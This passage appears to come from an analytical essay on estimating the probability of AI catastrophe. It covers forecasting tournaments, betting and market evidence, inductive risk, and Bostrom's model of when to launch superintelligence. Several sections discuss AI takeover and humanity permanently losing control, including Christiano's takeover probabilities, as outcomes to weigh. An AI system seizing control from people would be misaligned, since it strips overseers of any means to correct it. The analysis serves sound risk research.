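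The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-range risk. It found correlations close to zero, none of them significant. This doesn't rule out a weak link, because individual scores on only 38 questions across several subjects are noisy. The questions also gave forecasters little chance to show insight. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than the individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

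The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

Forecasters in other contests have also underestimated AI progress, as those in the tournament did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which professional superforecasters predicted progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and their predictions were much too low. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts underestimated it by even more.

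Newer forecasts from LEAP, the institute's standing panel, have also been too low. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them. AI therefore improved less than the scores suggest, though it still met the 2030 forecast years early.

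In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems: the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI system completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a figure of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

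Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark scores, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, who predicted AI progress by the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were nearly as close on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

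The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but for revenue only 58% of those ranges did.

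People who worry a lot about AI can forecast benchmarks well, but that is weak evidence for their worry, because forecasters with different views were about equally accurate. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean for jobs, let alone for human survival.

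### Scoring without an outcome

Some researchers have looked for ways to reward good forecasts without waiting for the event. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, recommends scoring short-range questions strictly and experimenting with methods for questions that can't be settled soon.

One of these methods is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used. It rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone works hard on the question and can't communicate, the best guide to the others' answers is the truth, so careful people will converge on it. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from conventional scoring.

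Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this carries over to AI. The method works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they think there is too little evidence about AI catastrophe for that. It also requires that forecasters have no easier way to guess one another's answers than estimating the risk carefully, but the tournament's published medians now give them one. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but knows that the last group's median was 3% scores better by answering close to 3%. Forecasts could then converge without becoming more accurate. Reciprocal scoring might still test whether forecasters understand their peers' views, but it can't show that the group is right.

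*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, in which the panel itself later decides the outcome. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Because people in 2030 may well disagree about which one came true, it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of that year. Those forecasts can be scored against the panel's choices.

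The panel's average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By early December the institute had corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario matches best.

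The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway. The average share they expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The survey scored answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer would be 36%. If it had scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the share they think most likely. Under the survey's rule, an expert with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

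Nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from the published shares, because the survey didn't ask how reliable they expected the panel to be. Some respondents probably also misread the question, as at least one superforecaster later said he had. The institute's staff defended asking about the panel because it gave them something to score and because they trust the group's judgement more than any individual's. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that he didn't think the criticism affected them much. He may be right, but the disputed question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

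A later question avoids part of the problem. In 2026 panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This is the probability that the panel will reach that verdict, so a person who distrusts the panel might give a different probability that artificial general intelligence will exist by then.

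### What a good record is evidence for

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists resolved forecasts among the things the field lacks. More forecasts will resolve as benchmark and revenue questions reach their deadlines, but they will inform only some of the steps towards catastrophe. In a chain of steps like Carlsmith's, forecasters can build a track record on whether capable systems will exist and whether companies will deploy them, but they have no record on whether humanity would permanently lose control to such systems.

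Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have forecast AI milestones well deserve more trust when they forecast future ones, but add that the milestones easiest to score may mean little. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

The Metaculus employee goes further in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress are less believable when they dismiss AI as hype. This is reasonable when a low risk estimate depends on slow progress. A superforecaster who put extinction at 0.38% mainly because powerful AI seemed far off should have revised that estimate after the Olympiad result. A superforecaster who expected powerful AI but thought people would contain it has much less reason to revise theirs.

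Events short of catastrophe could test the later steps too. The same essay imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happened, it would favour the second person's worldview by 80 to 1.

The example also shows that some forecasts can be checked for consistency before anything happens. In the essay, the first person raises their estimate to one in a thousand after the attack. But a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already amount to a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their starting estimate. To be consistent, they must either raise their estimate now or plan to react less to the attack.

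Being unable to check a forecast doesn't show that it is too high. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that the uncertainty applies equally to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Another asked what policymakers should do if a large share of security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within a year at around 5%. No record could show that 5% is right, but ignoring the warning would mean treating the risk as close to zero, which no record supports either.

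## How values enter the probability itself

People's values affect their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, even though the expected utility formula has separate terms for probability and utility. This makes it hard to settle the probability first and argue about values afterwards. People need values to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe. A credence inferred from a person's bets also reflects how much that person would value money after a disaster. And experts may demand more or less evidence before they give a warning, depending on how much harm a mistake would do.

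### What counts as doom

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it drew a huge audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers calculate the risk of human extinction. It then gave the odds of "AI catastrophe" as 10%, 20%, or sometimes far higher. Many researchers use "catastrophe" more broadly, to include futures in which nobody dies, but readers could easily take it to mean extinction.

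An event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe even if it kills no one, but judging whether that has happened requires a view of what the potential is. A future in which AI systems run everything and treat people generously may lose very little if humanity's potential consists of people living well, but it is a catastrophe, however comfortable everyone is, if that potential includes people choosing their own future.

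Some thinkers wouldn't count human extinction as a loss if AI took humanity's place. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks of future AIs as descendants, and points out that the values of biological descendants would also drift away from ours. Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, has argued that AIs with goals of their own might be conscious, and that on a utilitarian view their lives could be worth about as much as the human lives they replaced. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves room for such views because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI.

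The table uses invented figures for one forecaster, who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI leads to one of four outcomes. Each column on the right applies a different definition of doom.

| Outcome | Chance | Over a tenth of humanity dies | People die out or lose control for good | People lose good lives for good | No valuable civilisation remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing of value follows | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
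| Everyone dies and AIs build a thriving civilisation | 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fifth of humanity dies and the rest recover | 4% | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIs take control and people live comfortably | 6% | No | Yes | No | No |
| P(doom) | | 9% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

The forecaster's expectations about what will happen are the same throughout, yet P(doom) ranges from 2% to 11%. Applying a definition can still require factual judgments. Someone who would welcome conscious successors but not unconscious ones also has to estimate whether the AIs would be conscious. The last step of Carlsmith's chain, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, also depends on both facts and values.

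In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published separate probabilities for several outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows them in diagrams. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from later systems that AIs build |
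| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from other mass deaths, 15% from other causes, such as a permanent dystopia |

Any of the three could be reported as Christiano's P(doom), though the highest is more than twice the lowest. The 22% chance of takeover and the 20% chance of mass death overlap, because some takeovers would kill most people, so the chance of at least one of them is 31%. Christiano thought most people would survive about half of the takeovers he pictured. A reader who accepted all his forecasts but didn't mind takeovers that most people survive would lower the 46% by about 11 points, to 35%.

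The remaining 54% can also include bad futures that are reversible. A reader of the *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gave the example of a dictatorship in which AI keeps one immortal person in power. Whether the damage was irreversible would depend on that person's psychology.

Earlier in 2023, Christiano had told a podcast that there was roughly a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead, and perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reached human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline. Christiano published the separate figures partly because people kept confusing them. He called them best guesses with "0.5 significant figures" and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

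### Why bets don't show what people believe

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all connected credences to betting. But someone's bets can misrepresent their beliefs, because a prize may be worth more to them in some circumstances than in others, which economists call state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines asking a local expert who will win an election. She expects one candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings would matter to her afterwards. She therefore bets on his opponent, and anyone who copies her bets will back the candidate she expects to lose.

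The same thing can happen with AI. For small bets, the odds at which a person is willing to bet are:

betting odds = odds they believe × (value of money after a catastrophe ÷ value of money otherwise)

Suppose someone has a 10% credence in catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and money would be worth a tenth as much to them afterwards. They would bet at odds of 1 to 90, as if the probability were 1.1%. They would pay $1.10, rather than $10, for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens.

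| Value of money after a catastrophe, compared with otherwise | Probability that a 10% believer's bets suggest |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 53% |
| The same | 10% |
| Half as much | 5.3% |
| A tenth as much | 1.1% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The first row could apply to a disaster that leaves survivors in desperate need, so a person's bets can overstate their credence as well as understate it.

The problem can't be detected using the argument from guaranteed losses. The person in the example would pay $98.90 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe. Their prices for the two tickets add up to $100, so no bookmaker can lock in a profit against them. They bet exactly like someone who has a credence of 1.1% and values money equally whether or not a catastrophe happens. Paying forecasters under a proper scoring rule leads to the same distortion, since this person would do best by reporting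 1.1%.

Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only if a given prize has the same value in every state of the world. Baccelli explores this with a case that the mathematician Robert Aumann described in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and he thinks each is equally likely. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, his bets look like those of a man who gives her a two-in-three chance of survival. The bets meet all of Savage's conditions, so nothing in them shows that he actually thinks her chance is one in two.

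Mr Smith might instead become more cautious after losing his wife. Suppose that x dollars have a utility of x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on her death, which has a 50% chance, or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. With a $100 prize he prefers the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a $9 prize he bets on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. At least in this case, an observer who varied the prize would notice that his bets don't reveal a consistent view of which event is more likely.

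Changing what the person wins doesn't solve the problem. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probability an observer infers can depend on the currency of the bets. Suppose tinned food would be worth ten times as much after the catastrophe, and dollars a tenth as much. The person with the 10% credence then bets as if the probability were 1.1% when the stakes are dollars and 53% when they are tins. An observer who assumes that dollars keep their value will therefore infer a very different probability from one who assumes that tins do.

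Another possible remedy is to describe each prize more fully, for example as "$100 in a world after a catastrophe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains why this causes a problem for Savage's theory. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's proof requires preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states, including an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. In the AI case, people would have to value an act that gives them "$100 in a world after a catastrophe" when no catastrophe has happened.

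The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in the 1960s that avoids such impossible acts. It treats both beliefs and desires as attitudes to statements about the world, so people need only compare situations they consider possible. The desirability of a statement is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. But the same preferences usually fit more than one set of probabilities.

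Suppose someone gives catastrophe a probability of 10% and a desirability of −9, and gives no catastrophe a desirability of +1. The average is 0. Another person's numbers can be calculated from theirs:

new probability = old probability × (1 + 0.1 × old desirability)

new desirability = old desirability ÷ (1 + 0.1 × old desirability)

The second person gives catastrophe a probability of 1% and a desirability of −90, and gives no catastrophe a desirability of about +0.91, so the average is again 0. If the same formulas apply to every more detailed possibility, the two people rank all prospects identically. Their choices therefore can't reveal that one of them thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does.

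Many economists consider this a serious fault, because they think people's choices are the only evidence of what they believe. The philosopher James Joyce considers it a strength of Jeffrey's theory. He thinks reasonable rules about preferences shouldn't be enough to determine someone's beliefs, and that a theorist who wants a unique probability can add rules about belief itself.

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, recover the probability another way, by also using preferences under hypothetical odds. Suppose an interviewer asks the person with the 10% credence what they would pay for the $100 ticket if they knew the chance of catastrophe was 50%. They would pay about $9.10, which gives betting odds of 1 to 10. Since the assumed odds are 1 to 1, money must be worth a tenth as much to them after a catastrophe. Dividing their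 real betting odds of 1 to 90 by one-tenth gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% credence.

This method relies on what people say they would do in a hypothetical situation. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some such way. Interpreting a bet on catastrophe therefore requires taking people's word for something, even though bets seem attractive because they don't depend on people's word.

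### Wagers and market prices as evidence

These problems undermine the common accusation that people who say they fear AI don't act like it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the time they retire, but keeps paying into a pension. The savings are useless in 10% of cases and as valuable as ever in the other 90%, so the expected benefit falls by only a tenth. So saving as usual is compatible with a P(doom) of 10%, though harder to explain at 90%.

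People can design bets on catastrophe so that nobody has to collect after one. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before any catastrophe. But doubling over 13 years is interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, which some people would pay for an ordinary loan. His acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a high credence in doom, though other evidence leaves little doubt that his credence is high.

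Prediction markets have the additional problem that a bet on an existential catastrophe pays out only if the catastrophe happens, when the money would be worthless. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* mentions Robin Hanson's idea of selling tickets to refuges, with prices that would rise as people became more worried. A ticket would still be useful in a disaster, but its price would depend on how well the refuge would protect people and how much they value surviving in one, as well as on the probability of the disaster.

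Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* why some prices in ordinary financial markets can't reveal the probability of extinction, even though investors there have far more at stake. Suppose investors give extinction a 20% chance by 2050 and don't care about payments that arrive after it. They will pay 20% less today for any asset that pays out in 2050, whether a safe bond or a risky claim on a company's profits. The ratio of the two prices stays the same, so high share prices relative to bonds don't show that investors have dismissed the risk.

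Today's price of a future payment depends on the risk of extinction. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out each year, people would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be about one percentage point higher. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish point out that expectations of rapid growth would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. A high interest rate could therefore mean that investors expect either rapid growth or extinction.

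Andrews and Farboodi looked at yields on US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under a simple model, the average release lowered either expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and limitless abundance, because an extra dollar would be worthless in either.

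Investors are unlikely to have become less worried about extinction each time AI improved. If the extreme-outcome reading explained all the releases and the effects added up, investors would have cut the annual probability of such an outcome by almost three percentage points. They would have had to start with at least 3% a year, or about a one-in-four chance per decade. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that involve no change in the risk. For example, gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save more, or may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

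The pattern may also depend on which releases the researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of a proprietary model and rose by about the same amount around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With both kinds included, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Bond prices suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't provide a probability of catastrophe that could replace survey estimates.

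### The cost of being wrong

Values can also affect what experts say about a probability, even when their credences are the same. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. He argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

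The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. Giving a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Warning is better when:

p > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, it is 95%, a level of confidence many scientists require before announcing a finding.

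Suppose two AI researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One thinks mainly about deaths that a warning might prevent, and tells a journalist that AI threatens humanity. The other thinks about needless panic and lost medical advances, and says nobody has established such a threat. A reader would assume they disagree about AI, though they differ only about which mistake would be worse.

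In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different consequences, so no single threshold for acceptance would suit them all. On this view, both researchers in the example should report 5%.

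Jeffrey's advice also prevents people from counting the costs twice. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 2% but says 10%, because she thinks ignoring it would be much worse than overreacting. An official has already weighed those costs and decided to act on any risk above 5%. He acts on her 10%, though he would not have acted on 2%. Experts who fear seeming alarmist cause the opposite error when they report a 10% credence as 2%.

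Rudner had anticipated something like Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Rudner on different grounds, saying that ethical values bear on decisions about how to act but not on decisions about what to believe. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that later supporters of Rudner, including Heather Douglas, have failed to refute either Jeffrey or Levi.

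Douglas argues that researchers have to judge how bad different errors would be long before they state a conclusion. Her best-known case is research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying the borderline slides as tumours would risk too much regulation, while classifying them as tumour-free would risk too little. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on those decisions. Douglas doesn't think values should serve as evidence, though, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

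Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made a similar argument about climate models in 2010. Scientists build these models over decades, and at each stage they decide which features of the climate to represent well. A group that cares most about global temperature will make different choices from one that cares most about rainfall. These choices affect the probabilities the models produce, but so many people have made them over so long that nobody can now isolate and remove their effect. Reporting only probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended, therefore doesn't keep values out.

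AI forecasts contain similar choices, though they are easier to find. An analyst decides whether to examine AI takeover or human misuse of AI in detail, and the dangers of the one chosen get more attention. A survey's organisers choose which number to emphasise. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the mean answer to the extinction question was well above the median. An organiser who feared complacency might emphasise the mean, while one who feared panic might emphasise the median, and neither would be misreporting the results.

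Wendy Parker replied to Winsberg in 2014 that climate modellers often make choices for practical reasons, such as what is easy to program or what a computer can handle, so a choice doesn't always reflect a social value. She also thought that scientists shouldn't report precise probabilities when their knowledge doesn't support them. A slightly different modelling choice might move an estimate from 62% to 67%, but both figures could fall within the same broad range. Reporting coarser estimates would reduce the influence of values, though it might not remove it.

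Parker's advice seems even more suitable for AI catastrophe, where few people could defend 5% over 4% or 8%. A range from 2% to 20% would cover many of the choices an analyst might have made, and an official with a 1% threshold would still know to act. With a range from 0.5% to 10%, the official would have to decide which part to take more seriously.

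## How utilities set the risk worth taking

The highest risk worth taking depends on the utilities of whoever decides. Suppose a risky option leads either to a good outcome with utility G or to a bad one with utility B, and refusing it leads to an outcome with utility S. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, taking the risk has the higher expected utility when:

p < (G − S) ÷ (G − B)

A government that rates a successful AI release at +10, a catastrophe at −1,000 and refusal at 0 should accept any risk of catastrophe below about 1%. Published limits on the acceptable risk from building superhuman AI range from less than one in 100,000 to anything short of certain catastrophe. They differ because each calculation includes different gains and losses.

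### A gamble for people alive today

One of the highest of these thresholds, 97%, comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. He compares humanity's choice about whether to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) to a heart patient's choice about whether to have a dangerous operation. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline superintelligence still grow old and die, at a rate of about 170,000 a day, whereas someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

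He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

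(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This means that 1 − x must be more than 40/1,400, or about 3%, so x must be below 97%.

The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length. With a constant annual risk of death m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m₀ and m₁ be the annual risks before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, so launching is better when:

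x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%. Two people who agree that the risk is 50% should therefore make opposite choices if one expects medicine to stop ageing and the other expects 20 more years of ordinary life.

The formula also sets the value of a failed launch at zero, as if everyone died painlessly. Several readers objected that failure could be worse than death, for example if the owners of a powerful AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure ended that way, and the servitude was as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

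### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of launching later, when safety research has made the technology less dangerous. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. With r as the continuous rate of that fall, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

At the threshold, the safety gained by waiting a little longer balances the lives lost to ordinary causes in the meantime. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula and affects only how long it takes to reach the threshold.

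If safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, r is 0.051 and the threshold is 32%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is 8.8 years, during which about a fifth of the people alive today would die. Life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. If the risk starts at 80%, the wait is 18 years, and if it starts at 20%, there is no reason to wait because the risk is already below the threshold.

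The best wait before launch is longest when safety progress is moderate. From the same 50% starting risk, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about four if it halves every year.

Bostrom then changes the utilities. He first discounts the future by 3% a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year today. Next he doubles the quality of life after a successful launch. Finally he adds diminishing returns, because people may value their first extra decade more than their hundredth. With the degree of diminishing returns he takes from health economics studies, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. Someone with these preferences would risk death to double their remaining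 life only if the chance of winning were at least 60%. The table applies his formulas to a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year.

| What the calculation counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | about 9 years | about 31% |

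Discounting delays the launch in the second row because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that make the gamble attractive. If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting brings the launch forward, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

People with the same values can still differ in what they stand to lose. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as many theories of justice do, would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

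He also doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers may learn much more from studying a system with human-level abilities than from studying its weaker predecessors. In the versions that include this burst of progress, the best plan is usually to reach that capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

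### What the calculation leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to people alive today a kind of deniability clause. If anyone complains that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that they are only what the person-affecting view implies. Häggström thinks a scholar is also responsible for which question he chooses to study first. He also objects that Bostrom should ask what people want instead of measuring their well-being. He suspects most people would find it absurd to accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider that people care about others, and argues that the old caring about the young roughly cancels out the young caring about the old, but he considers only concern for people already alive.

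Other critics said the choice of moral view had decided the answer in advance. Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more complicated ethics. He thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies, as his earlier papers did for future generations. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

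That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the result is sensitive to even a modest concern for future generations. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk, they could then wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

Another reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the first formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no different from the certain death of a random 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because the second is certain to leave survivors.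 Bostrom answered that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

Critics also asked why people should need superintelligence to live longer. Ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, might slow ageing, and someone who expected that would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would favour a later launch. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if human-level AI is decades away. He doesn't give it a probability, although the gain from gambling depends on that probability.

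Repeating the calculation every year would not put off the launch forever. The risk falls while people wait, so a person who recalculates a year later gets a wait that is a year shorter. But Bostrom acknowledges that people could still postpone indefinitely if they found a reason to wait each time.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Even Häggström considers it excessive to require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Changing the utilities would not answer this objection, because it is about one group gambling on behalf of everyone else.

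### When future people count

On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of those alive today. Bostrom took this view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, arguing that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it reduces existential risk. In a later paper, quoted by Häggström, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

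Suppose that humanity will flourish for a billion years if it survives. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of that future, about as much as one percentage point of extinction risk loses in expectation. Someone who holds this view should be willing to wait millions of years for a small gain in safety.

In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait on the person-affecting view was 8.8 years. If the aim is instead to maximise the expected length of a billion-year future, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, the best wait is about 330 years. Other threats would shorten this, because a successful superintelligence might remove them. If they carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until the launch, and none afterwards, the best wait would be about 64 years.

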